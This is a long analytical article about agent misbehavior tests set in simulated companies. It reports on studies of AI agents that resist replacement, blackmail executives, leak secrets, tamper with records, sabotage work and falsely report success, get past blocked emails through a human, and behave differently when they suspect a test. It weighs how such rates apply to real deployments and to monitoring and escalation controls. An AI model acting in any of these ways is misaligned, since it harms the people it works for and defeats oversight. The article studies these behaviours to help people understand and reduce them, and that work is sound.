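# Weighting misbehavior rates from thin simulated organizations by how AI agents are really deployed

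## Simulated companies and the misbehavior rates they produce

AI developers and independent researchers test language models for harmful behavior. Many of these tests now take place in made-up companies. The testers write the company's emails, give the model a job there, and count how often it misbehaves, for example by blackmailing a manager or passing secrets to a competitor. The resulting misbehavior rate is sometimes very high. Working out what it implies for organizations that really use AI is a separate and harder problem.

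The tests concern AI agents. On its own, a large language model only takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer puts it inside other software, called the scaffold. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes the scaffold as a layer between the model and its surroundings. The scaffold turns incoming information, such as emails, files and chat messages, into text for the model. It then checks the model's output for commands, known as tool calls, carries them out, and feeds the results back so that the model can take a further step. An agent with an email account can therefore send a blackmail letter that an ordinary chatbot could only draft.

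A simulated organization is the set of texts and tools that stands in for a workplace during such a test. It usually has a handful of named people, some messages between them and one or two tools. It rarely has a legal department, audit logs or a complaints procedure. An organization is thin if it has few people, rules, reviewers, escalation routes or records around the agent, and thick if it has many. Real workplaces can be thin too, such as a one-person firm that leaves an agent in charge of its inbox overnight.

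### How one test run works

The best-known example is *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several developers, published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its main setting is a fictional company called Summit Bridge. The researchers began with a demonstration in which Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a real desktop computer, reading screenshots and clicking through an email program. This was too slow for hundreds of runs, so for the larger experiments they gave the models the same material as plain text.

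Each run starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before everything else. The prompt gives the model the role of "Alex", an agent that oversees the company's email and can send messages without human approval. The main version also gives it the goal of serving American interests. Every version requires the model to deliberate about its next steps.

The model then receives an inbox that mixes routine emails with ones that matter to the scenario. It can learn from one thread that Kyle Johnson, a new executive, will shut Alex down that afternoon and install a replacement with a more global outlook. It can infer from another that Kyle, who is married, is having an affair. The first thread is the provocation, the event that gives the agent a reason to misbehave, and the second gives it a way to do so.

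The model then writes out its reasoning and makes its tool calls. It may accept the shutdown, argue against it, or send Kyle an email that threatens to expose him. Nothing leaves the simulation. A second model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, reads and classifies the transcript, and some fixed text searches supplement its classification. The researchers repeat the run 100 times for each model. The scenario rate is how often a model does the harmful act in one constructed scenario, which here is the share of runs that contain blackmail.

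The researchers also removed the alternatives, using emails that imply that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were temporarily out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors shared his views. They did this because a model with only one way to protect its goal produces one kind of misbehavior, which is easy to count and compare. But this also removed the steps an employee in a real company would probably try first.

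### The rates, and what moved them

The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in blackmail. In the first column of figures, the model faced replacement and had a goal that clashed with the company's new direction. In the second, it had no assigned goal, and the emails described a replacement with the same priorities and better performance.

| Model | Goal conflict and replacement | Replacement only |
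|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 |
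| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 |

A hundred runs measure the misbehavior rate in a scenario fairly well. For Claude Opus 4's rate of 96 percent, the usual 95 percent confidence interval is about 90 to 98 percent. That interval applies to further runs of the same prompt, not to a different company with different emails.

Small changes to the setting greatly affected the rates. Without the goal conflict, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80 percent to zero, while Claude Opus 4's barely changed. With neither a goal conflict nor a threat, none of the models blackmailed anyone. Three lines in the system prompt prohibiting such conduct lowered Claude Opus 4's rate from 96 to 37 percent, and a minor addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's from zero to 12 percent. Rates were also sensitive to the prompt in the study's second scenario, where the model works for a military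 contractor and a supposed competitor asks it for confidential blueprints. Claude Opus 4 leaked them in 2 to 84 percent of runs, depending on which of eight goals the prompt assigned.

The researchers repeatedly revised these prompts against Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 to make harmful behavior more likely. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the resulting rate describes a scenario that someone selected because the rate was high. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), who searched for failures in newer models in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, advise caution about their own frequencies for that reason.

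### When the model suspects a test

In another experiment, the researchers added a notice to the system prompt saying that the model was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should work out which before acting. In 500 runs with Claude Opus 4, the model wrote that the situation was real in 21.4 percent and an evaluation in 64.8 percent, and took no position in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs it described as real and 6.5 percent of those it described as an evaluation.

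Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Anthropic raised the possibility that this awareness makes a model behave better, in which case test results would understate its misbehavior at work. The difference in blackmail rates between runs the model called real and runs it called a test is weak evidence for this. The researchers cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its actions. The runs also were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so whatever led the model to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely.

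The notice seems to have had a large effect. Even if every undecided run had ended in blackmail, the rate would have been at most about 30 percent of the 500 runs. Without the notice, the same model had blackmailed in 86 or 96 percent of runs, depending on the version. The researchers suggest that models may take a scenario as real unless something in the prompt leads them to doubt it.

### What has happened since

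These figures are out of date. All 16 models have newer successors, and the Claude models no longer behave this way in the original scenario. The change came with Claude Sonnet 4.5, later in 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's safety tests, records two deceptive actions in about 52,000 prompts from an enlarged version of the suite. In a later summary of its work, quoted on the link blog skybrian, Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received a perfect score.

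Part of the explanation is that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but no other released models, on generated scenarios similar in structure to the test, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's experiments, training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up a similar temptation lowered the average misbehavior rate on three tests from 22 to 15 percent. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3 percent. Yet training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehavior on broader automated audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, worked as well on the test and better on a wider assessment.

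Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same gap. Its blackmail rate is near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues find that it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training. A low rate in a simulated scenario is therefore no easier to generalize to real deployment than a high one.

The improvement is also harder to interpret because models can recognize that they are being tested. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models with the perfect score, often wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic declined to publish the model's full results on the suite because it did not trust them to represent how the model would act in a real emergency, according to a passage of the system card reproduced on software developer Simon Willison's website.

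Anthropic researchers looked for patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that accompany fictional, fake or test-like material. They then suppressed those patterns while the model worked through 100 generated scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave. Without suppression, the model took no harmful action in any scenario and wrote that it was in a test more than 80 percent of the time. With suppression, such remarks became much rarer, and the rate of harmful actions was between zero and 5 percent for most patterns and 8 or 9 percent at most. Suppressing ten randomly chosen patterns produced no harmful actions, so the increase was probably not due only to general damage to the model.

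This is better evidence than the 55.1 and 6.5 percent split, because the researchers intervened on the suspected cause. It also points to a smaller effect. The highest rate was still below the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11 percent, and the rate stayed at zero on a separate set of scenarios about financial crime. None of these scenarios was Summit Bridge, for which a comparable figure would be more informative. The underlying trend has continued with Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026. Anthropic reported that it made significantly more remarks about testing than earlier models, with only modest effects on behavior so far.

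### Three claims that a rate might support

A figure such as 96 percent can serve as evidence for three different claims, and public discussion tends to run them together.

The possibility claim is that a model of this kind can do the act without anyone asking for it, and a single clear transcript is enough to establish it. The scenario-rate claim is that the model does the act in a given share of runs of one scenario. Establishing it requires repeated runs and a reliable way of grading them. The population-rate claim is about how often the act happens across all real use, per stated unit of exposure, such as a deployment or an hour of work, and runs of a single scenario cannot establish it, however many there are.

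The 2025 study claims that this misbehavior is possible and reports how often it occurred in the test scenarios. It gives no rate for real deployments, and several of its caveats warn against inferring one. Anthropic knew of no real case at the time. The researchers thought it unlikely that any of their exact scenarios would occur, though all were conceivable, and they described the current probability of such harm as very low. They acknowledged that real deployments usually offer more options than failure or harm. They also worried that their prompts had placed the important facts so close together that the affair looked like leverage to be used.

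The study makes only qualitative claims about the world outside its simulations. It predicts that the risk will grow as companies deploy agents more widely, and it suggests that more realistic scenarios might produce higher rates, since models misbehaved more when they judged the situation real. That would make the study's rates too low, whereas the previous two considerations suggest they are too high. The study therefore does not settle whether its rates are too high or too low for a real company in the same predicament, or how many companies are ever in that predicament.

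### Objections to the step from test to world

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) examines research that describes AI failures in human terms such as deception or self-preservation, though it does not single out the Summit Bridge experiments. It proposes sorting evidence by the claims it supports. Behavioral evidence supports a statement of the form "under this setting and this evaluator, the behavior occurs at rate *p*", which is a scenario rate with its conditions stated. Functional evidence must show that the behavior reliably leads to a harmful effect in a context that could plausibly occur in deployment, across reasonable variations in wording, users and circumstances. Causal evidence must show why the behavior occurs.

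A measured misbehavior rate can depend on the evaluator. Gupta and colleagues regraded one set of model outputs from another line of misalignment research, using different judge models and cut-off rules, and the measured rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. The Summit Bridge rates may depend less on the grader, because blackmail is easier to recognize than most misconduct, but any estimate based on a scenario rate still includes the grader's errors.

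The causes of misbehavior matter for a similar reason. The same paper cites a case in which models appeared to resist being shut down, but later work traced much of the behavior to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. If that is the cause, the behavior's frequency in deployment depends on how often real instructions are ambiguous in the same way, and counting shutdown threats would be the wrong way to estimate it. The paper accepts that behavioral results can already justify monitoring, disclosure and further investigation, but objects to presenting uncertain evidence as settled.

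Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly criticize questionnaires, in which researchers describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. Researchers who infer real conduct from the answers must assume that the answers carry over to an agent with a scaffold and tools, and that behavior in the tested situations carries over to the other situations that matter. The 2025 study does better on the first assumption because its models acted through an email tool. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young therefore rate it as substantially better than questionnaires, but they note that its construct validity is undemonstrated, meaning that nobody has shown that it measures the broad tendency it is supposed to measure.

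The assumption about situations is essential to a population rate. The two authors observe that a few tests are enough to judge whether a car is safe to drive, because it will behave in much the same way on other roads. An agent's behavior varies too much for a few tests to be enough, and a few severe lapses can change the overall verdict. In the Summit Bridge results, for example, changing a few sentences moved one model from 80 percent to zero.

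Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest building models that are known to have a dangerous tendency and checking whether the test catches them across varied scaffolds and situations. A test that passed would deserve more trust as a detector. But neither this check nor the kind of functional evidence that Gupta and colleagues ask for would supply a population rate, because both leave out how common each situation is.

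A population rate weights each kind of setting by its share of real use. That share depends on what is counted. If every deployment counts equally, an agent that works alone through the night is one among thousands, and its setting hardly affects the rate. But the same setting could outweigh all the others if the weights are based on the hours in which nobody would notice a harmful email in time to stop it.

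## What makes an organization thin, and how that changes agent behavior

Weighting each kind of setting by its share of real use requires first deciding which settings belong together. "Thin" is a loose label because it covers several features of a workplace that need not occur together. A two-person firm may log every command its agent runs, while a bank with a large compliance department may let an agent send emails that nobody reads first. If these features affect agents differently, two thin settings can have very different misbehavior rates.

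### The parts of thinness

The table separates six features that can vary independently.

| Part | Thin setting | Thick setting |
|---|---|---|
| People | One person, or nobody at work | Colleagues, managers and outsiders who answer messages |
| Written policy | No rule covers the act | A rule covers the act and states who may permit it |
| Escalation routes | Nobody to take a concern to | A person or office with a duty to respond |
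| Review before action | Commands take effect at once | Someone approves risky commands first |
| Logging | No lasting record | A record that the agent cannot alter and that someone reads |
| Ordinary work | A few messages, mostly about the crisis | Hundreds of messages, nearly all routine |

Five of these features can serve as safeguards. The amount of ordinary work may also affect an agent's behavior, though organizations don't add routine email to make agents safer. A message about a shutdown stands out more among five emails than among five hundred, and a model may treat a message that stands out too much as a cue or as a sign of a test.

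A safeguard can change what the agent tries to do, or it can block or undo the agent's actions. A rule against blackmail can affect the agent only if the agent has read it, but a filter on outgoing mail can catch a blackmail message even if the agent doesn't know the filter exists. Most simulations measure only attempts. A run of the Summit Bridge scenario counts as blackmail even if a real company's filter would have held the message back. A scenario's misbehavior rate can therefore show how an agent responds to the organization it sees, but it leaves out most of what a real organization would do in response.

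A short prompt may also show only a small part of a larger organization. Summit Bridge, for instance, has a board that the agent cannot reach. If an inbox never mentions a legal department, the model may conclude that there is none, or it may assume that there is one, as in most companies of that size. Researchers who want to know how agents behave in a one-person business would have to tell the model that the business has only one person.

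The agent's surroundings, meaning everything it can read or reach, are also distinct from its operator, the person or company that deploys it and answers for it. A coding agent may have bare surroundings, such as a sealed environment with only a task file and a command line, while its operator is thick, with a security team that watches every connection. Conversely, a founder who works alone can give an agent a laptop full of board minutes, contracts and letters from lawyers. The agent's choices depend mostly on its surroundings, whereas the chance that someone catches a harmful act depends mostly on the operator. Counting companies by size would not measure either very well.

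### Rewriting the blackmail scenario

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, a critic of the 2025 blackmail study, rewrote its scenario to look more like ordinary business. In the new version, a company plans to move one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to OpenAI's o3 model, a kind of switch that software teams really make. The rewrite also drops the rushed timetable, makes the staff more professional, and changes the surname of the executive's lover, because Claude had often guessed that she was related to the chief executive. Claude Opus 4 ran ten times on each of three variants, two with the affair and one without.

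Claude blackmailed the executive in 1 of the 30 runs. In the original scenario without a goal conflict, the same model had done so in 86 percent of runs. Part of the drop occurred because ten of the 30 runs contained no affair to use as a threat. nostalgebraist also suspected that the rewrite had made it less clear that no other decision-maker was available. If so, the rewrite accidentally suggested that Claude could escalate to someone else, which may explain some of the remaining drop.

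Resistance was much more common than blackmail. Claude accepted the switch in about half the runs. In other runs, it told employees about the affair or invented technical problems to argue that the switch was unsafe. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described the switch as an existential threat.

nostalgebraist then deleted an instruction from the system prompt that asked the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In ten further runs of one variant, Claude showed no self-preservation reasoning and seemed to try to help the switch succeed, although it sometimes emailed a colleague with concerns about the executive. The company was exactly as thin as before. Yet deleting the same instruction from the original scenario did not stop the blackmail, so the effect of one sentence depended on the rest of the text.

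### Adding an escalation channel

Francesca Gomez's 2025 study changed the simulated organization itself, adapting measures that companies use against disloyal employees to the blackmail scenario. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes the main result: across 10 models, an escalation channel under external control lowered the blackmail rate from 38.73 to 1.21 percent. This reduction of about 97 percent is the clearest evidence that a single feature of a thick organization can greatly change agent behavior.

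The original researchers had closed off the model's other options, so a likely explanation is that the channel gave it another way to protect its goal. But a model can only use a channel it has read about, and it can also infer from the description how the company expects it to behave. Either explanation would account for a lower rate. If the reduction comes from the extra option, a real company needs a working channel, and the effect may fade once an agent finds that nobody replies. If it comes from the implied expectation, a sentence in the prompt might be enough.

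The scenario's designers tuned its wording to produce blackmail, so almost any change, helpful or not, is likely to reduce the blackmail rate. Some of the fall may therefore come from Gomez changing the text at all, rather than from the content of the changes. A comparison with an equally long but irrelevant addition would help to separate these effects.

This experiment is hard to repeat usefully with current models on the published scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a rerun of the blackmail and espionage scenarios in which none of 48 outputs contained the harmful act, and it calls for harder, less public scenarios. An escalation channel cannot lower a rate of zero, although that zero may partly reflect the models' awareness of being evaluated. Lynch and colleagues mention that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of this awareness in the original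 blackmail scenario, the rate rose from zero to about 7 percent.

### Varying the parts independently

A fairer test would change each part separately and choose the scenarios without favoring one version. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) came closest. Most of the team came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They built 11 simulated environments, including an email assistant, a spam filter and a security analyst, then randomly varied 12 features and collected about 629,000 runs from 23 models. They measured what they call unsanctioned behavior, most of it milder than blackmail, such as hiding a message from a chief executive or dismissing a security alert.

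They analyzed the results with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The probability of an unsanctioned act is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

where b is a baseline for one model in one environment, and each c is the contribution of one feature's current setting. Each feature thus multiplies the odds of misbehavior by a fixed factor. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1 percent to about 2 percent, or a rate of 33 percent to 50 percent. This makes it possible to compare a feature's effect across models that misbehave at very different rates.

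Several of the 12 features roughly match parts of thinness. Instructions had some of the largest and most consistent effects. Models misbehaved less when the system prompt told them to avoid acts that people would disapprove of, or to consult people when unsure. Review had weaker and less consistent effects. In one version, a user said she would check the agent's emails afterwards. In another, staff would review external emails before they went out, which the researchers treated as a change in whether the act would succeed. Neither kind of change often had a large effect. Claims about whether people could read the model's reasoning, the nearest equivalent to logging, also had mixed effects.

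This suggests that the prospect of review does little to discourage these models from trying to send bad emails, though a reviewer who blocks one still prevents the harm. An operator that relies on review should therefore expect steady attempts and needs reviewers who actually check.

When the environments contained more ordinary work irrelevant to the task, Anthropic's models misbehaved more, Meta's misbehaved less, Google's hardly changed, and OpenAI's gave mixed results. The additions were modest, however. In the spam-filter environment, for example, the number of emails rose from 8 to 16, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would behave with the thousands of messages in a real inbox.

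The formula also contains no terms for combinations of features. If review deters an agent only when a written rule defines the offense, the regression will average that effect over runs with and without the rule. The instruction nostalgebraist deleted mattered in one version of the scenario but not in another, which suggests that such combined effects exist.

Two further problems limit how far the results apply to real workplaces. The first versions of the environments typically produced no misbehavior, so the researchers modified them until they did. They tested the changes on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models, which makes the comparison between features fairer, but they say it is unclear whether the results apply to more natural settings. Evaluation awareness also changed with the surroundings. Among the Claude 4.5 models, implied review affected how often a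 model remarked that it was in a test about as much as a goal conflict did. A thicker simulation may therefore change behavior partly by changing evaluation awareness.

### When more policy makes compliance worse

Written rules are the easiest safeguard to add. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company and choose among five vendors for toner cartridges. The cheapest vendor with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without one charged $2,800.

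Some models broke a rule more often when the system prompt also described how it was enforced. When the prompt said only that a new regulation required a certified vendor, ten of the twelve models complied every time, and the other two did so in 96 and 83 percent of runs. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. The fine only equaled the money saved, so with an audit unlikely, breaking the rule was cheaper on average. Compliance fell to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 48 percent for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time.

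People could also weaken the rule. Compliance dropped sharply when managers asked for savings and when employees pressed for an exception, and a general mandate to follow the rules only partly offset this. Colleagues are not automatically a safeguard, since they also bring deadlines, budgets and reasons to make an exception.

The violations were often easy to find. In 94 percent of more than 6,000 cases, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning before recommending a vendor that broke it. A company that logged this reasoning could have caught most of the violations, provided someone read the log.

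### Teams made of agents

Companies increasingly surround an agent with other agents, which makes the organization around it look thicker without adding any people. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. It tested them on ten consulting assignments, based on conduct that US regulators had alleged to be unlawful, and on two software projects.

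With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams achieved more of the client's business goals than single agents did, but behaved less ethically. In the consulting tasks, they scored about 0.48 lower on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference remained when the researchers removed all refusals, and human raters also judged the teams' proposals to be less ethical.

The transcripts suggest why. A manager agent divided the work, and agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, stopped considering the ethics of the whole project. In the consulting teams, some agents raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. Reviewers in the software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one case, an agent that had written a balanced news-ranking program approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation.

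Across 90 sampled consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, the team's size and structure made little difference to the ethics gap. The choice of model mattered more. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and in a project on treating sepsis, but it stayed the same in the news project. The two GPT models showed no comparable gap overall. These results don't support a general rule that teams behave worse, or the assumption that an agent's colleagues will restrain it.

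*Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, an essay on simulated companies, describes a team that produced a false record without any member setting out to lie. Five agents played the heads of operations, finance, customer success, engineering and risk at a field-service company after an outage at an important customer. The agents received evidence over several rounds, and all of them received the decisive facts in about the fifth round.

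By then each agent had begun to build on the others' summaries. The finance agent wrote about the timing of a release without mentioning the decision to hold back its approval. The engineering agent adopted that account and dropped the decision entirely, and the operations agent updated the work order to match. When the decisive facts arrived, the agents kept to their earlier story. As a result, the billing system showed the clock for the customer's service guarantee as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to require a credit and a review. A single agent running the same scenario with the same random seeds did not drift this way.

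The essay doesn't report the number of runs, so it shows that drift can happen but gives little evidence of how often. It also lists attempts that did not produce drift. In some, the evidence was visible too early, or the prompts told the agents to revise outdated explanations. In several, every role could see the same lasting document, which suggests that a shared record may matter more than the number of colleagues.

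### Thick settings where agents still misbehaved

If thickness reliably made agents safe, harmful acts would be rare in simulations with lawyers, managers and ways to raise a concern. Lynch and colleagues built several such simulations in 2026 and ran each scenario 20 times per model. An auditor model follows a written outline to play the people and systems around the agent, and a GPT-5.5 judge classifies the finished transcript.

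In the fraud scenario, a founder is closing his startup and gives an agent access to his laptop. The files show a $35,000 payment to his personal account and include a note from the lawyer telling him not to send investors a final figure until she approves it. One investor asks why the figure looks low. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 sent the unapproved figure to 11 investors, drafted a reply that left out the payment, and replaced the entry in the accounts with a generic reserve. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes.

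The leak scenario is set at a fictional version of Anthropic, where the agent finds evidence that the company is about to publish a misleading safety result. Internal escalation has worked there before. In the main transcript, the agent takes its concern to the team lead and then to the company's leadership, who review the concern and tell the agent to drop it. The researchers counted how often a model itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission.

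The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which each model did the harmful act.

| Model | Tampered with records | Disclosed information externally |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
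| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 |

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of the rate. The 95 percent interval is about 84 to 100 percent for 20 out of 20, about 5 to 36 percent for 3 out of 20, and 0 to about 16 percent for 0 out of 20. The difference between the top and bottom of the tampering column is far too large to be chance, but neighboring models may not differ.

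The comparison between models has another weakness, which the researchers call adverse selection. They searched for failures by revising each scenario against a few models, so another model may score low only because nobody looked for a version in which it would misbehave. This cannot explain every low score, because much of the work on the fraud scenario targeted Claude Opus 4.5, which still tampered with records in only two runs.

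A lawyer's instruction and a questioning investor were not enough to stop every model. It is unclear what effect they had, if any, because there was no matching version of the scenario without them. DeepSeek V4 could hardly have done worse in a thin company, but for models with middling misbehavior rates, the lawyer might have prevented many attempts or none.

A thick setting also offers opportunities that a thin one lacks, such as the chance to write to other people. In another run of the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 recognized the fraud, passed facts from the founder's files to the lawyer, and later warned investors after the founder had told it to stop. The researchers regard this as misbehavior too, because an agent that is wrong about its user could do serious damage.

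The leak scenario shows a similar problem with controls. In the main transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. The model then gave evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped her word a post to other companies. The count of external disclosures excludes such cases because a person sent the information. In earlier versions of the scenario with a more active human intermediary, the model itself also disclosed more.

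In another case study, a check before release did catch the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at a fictional AI laboratory, secretly disabled the central step, and reported success. It covertly sabotaged the work in some way in 11 of its 20 runs. In the main transcript, the project lead then asked specific questions before release, including whether the summary had left out any local changes, and the model admitted what it had done. Having a manager had not prevented the sabotage, but her final check kept the team from relying on the result. A scenario rate that counts only the sabotage would not distinguish this laboratory from one with no release check.

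### The dispute over realism

All of this evidence comes from invented workplaces, and researchers disagree about what it can show. Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the 2025 study, accepts that its scenarios are unrealistic but defends them as existence proofs. They show that Anthropic's training to make its models helpful, honest and harmless can fail even when nobody asks the model to do harm.

Hubinger also accepts that the model may be continuing what looks like a story in which blackmail comes next. He thinks this does not excuse the behavior, because developers cannot be sure that ordinary use never looks like a story to the model. He compares the research to a binary search between fictional scenarios that produce misbehavior and realistic ones that do not, with the goal of finding the most realistic scenario that still produces misbehavior.

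An existence proof shows only that a failure can happen. It still gives developers something to fix, and the later improvement in Claude's scores suggests that this was useful, however often the failure happens in real companies.

According to nostalgebraist, the main problem is that the argument doesn't connect the test to any real harm. A complete argument would name a situation that could occur and show that it would give the model inputs similar to those in the test, that the model would respond the same way, and that this response would make the situation worse. In this view, the Summit Bridge story is so strange that nobody can say what its real counterpart would be, or whether the act would be wrong there.

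The rewritten scenarios partly meet this demand, because companies do replace one model with another. nostalgebraist found them more alarming than the original and reported that they were not hard to find. But the evidence is a few dozen runs of one outdated model, and when nostalgebraist retested one variant without a particular instruction, the resistance disappeared. A real developer could easily write such an instruction, though nobody has shown how many do. The outcome also depends on the operator. If Claude invents a technical objection to its replacement, a team that tests the claim loses an afternoon, but a founder who trusts it may cancel the switch.

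Another argument is that the tests are strange, but real use is often strange too, or "unhinged". One popular technique for coding agents, the Ralph Wiggum loop, repeatedly feeds an agent the same prompt until it finishes the task. People leave these loops running overnight without supervision. Developers also write system prompts in capital letters that stress how critical it is to obey. Software faults can trap a model in repetitive reasoning while it still has access to its tools. A model may even reject a recent event as false, and so treat a real request as fiction.

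Models sometimes act recklessly in ordinary work, without a threat of replacement or a secret affair to prompt them. While Anthropic's staff were using Claude Opus 4.6 internally, it switched on a setting whose name included a warning that anyone who used it for another purpose would be fired. Another time, it suspected that one of its processes was broken and shut down all of that user's processes on the system.

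These examples weaken the objection that no real agent works under pressure with nobody watching. They are much weaker evidence for blackmail, since an overnight coding loop usually involves no executive with a secret and no plan to replace the agent. They mainly suggest a risk of accidents, and the argument's author doesn't explain specifically how those could lead to a catastrophe. Usage data would be needed to determine what share of their working hours agents spend in these conditions.

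## Counting deployments, agent-hours and unmonitored agent-hours

How common thin settings are depends on what is counted. Downey (2015), in *The Inspection Paradox is Everywhere*, gives the example of college students whose reported class sizes might average 56, while the college reports an average of 31. Both figures can be correct, because the college counts each class once, while a class of 100 appears 100 times in the students' answers. Similarly, thin settings could be a small share of the places where agents work but a large share of the hours they work.

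### The units

| Unit | What counts as one | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | A company, public body or person that operates agents | How many operators lack basic safeguards? |
| Deployment | One agent setup, with its instructions, tools and permissions | How many setups need a change, such as an escalation channel? |
| Session | One run of an agent, from start to stop | How often does a run go wrong? |
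| Tool call | One command that the scaffold carries out for the model | How many actions do agents take? |
| Agent-hour | One agent working for one hour | How much working time do agents spend in each setting? |
| Unmonitored agent-hour | An agent-hour in which no person or automated reviewer is placed to notice a harmful act and stop it in time | For how long could a harmful act go through unopposed? |

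These units can give very different pictures of the same work. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that checks proofs in statistics papers. Because long sessions are expensive, the system splits one unattended job into short sessions that each handle at most three results. An operator counting sessions would see many brief runs, even if nobody had looked at the work all night. The system can also sleep until the account's usage limit resets, and this idle time should not count as agent-hours.

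The unit also changes a measured rate. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) gave 200 agents the same 18 tasks and recorded how often they went beyond the assignment, for example by opening something outside the task folder. This happened in 18 percent of tasks, but 36 percent of agents did it at least once. The per-agent figure can only grow as the agents complete more tasks, while the per-task figure may stay the same.

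Incident counts don't solve this problem because, as Jiang and Colditz point out, incident reports give no rate unless someone also knows the size of the population in which the incidents could have occurred. The count also depends on the unit chosen. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of AI agent failures, counts records rather than victims or downloads. It has 487 records, and an agent took the action in 380 of them. Converting either number to a rate per agent-hour would require usage data from all the places that could have contributed a record.

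### Length-biased sampling

Suppose the gaps between buses alternate between 20 and 40 minutes. Half of the gaps last 40 minutes, but a person who arrives at a random moment is twice as likely to land in a 40-minute gap as in a 20-minute one, as *When intuition fails, how to use probability and statistics* (2021) explains. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling because the chance of selecting something is proportional to how long it lasts.

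An inspector who picks deployments at random from a list is equally likely to pick any of them. If the inspector instead checks whichever agents are running at a random moment, an agent that runs 20 hours a day is ten times as likely to be checked as one that runs two.

Real usage data can have this bias too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled individual tool calls from the company's public API, through which other companies' software uses its models. Agents that make many calls in a row, such as coding agents that repeatedly edit files, therefore take up more of the sample than agents that finish in a few steps. Anthropic notes that the sample reflects the volume of agent activity, but not necessarily the distribution of deployments. The sample is suitable for questions about actions, but it is hard to convert into other units because Anthropic cannot reliably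 link separate API requests into sessions.

Tests of AI systems can understate the size of the weak areas that users encounter. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats these weak areas as gaps of different lengths. A benchmark that picks gaps at random is equally likely to pick short and long ones, but users land in long gaps more often. In the paper's basic model, the average gap that a user lands in is twice as long as the average gap in the benchmark. Counting every simulated company once in a test suite is similar, since it ignores how long agents spend in each kind of company.

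### The formula and an invented fleet

For each deployment i, let hᵢ be its agent-hours per day and uᵢ the fraction of those hours that are unmonitored. The thin share of unmonitored hours is then

thin share = (sum of hᵢ × uᵢ over thin deployments) / (sum of hᵢ × uᵢ over all deployments)

Setting every uᵢ to 1 gives the thin share of agent-hours. Setting every hᵢ to 1 as well gives the thin share of deployments.

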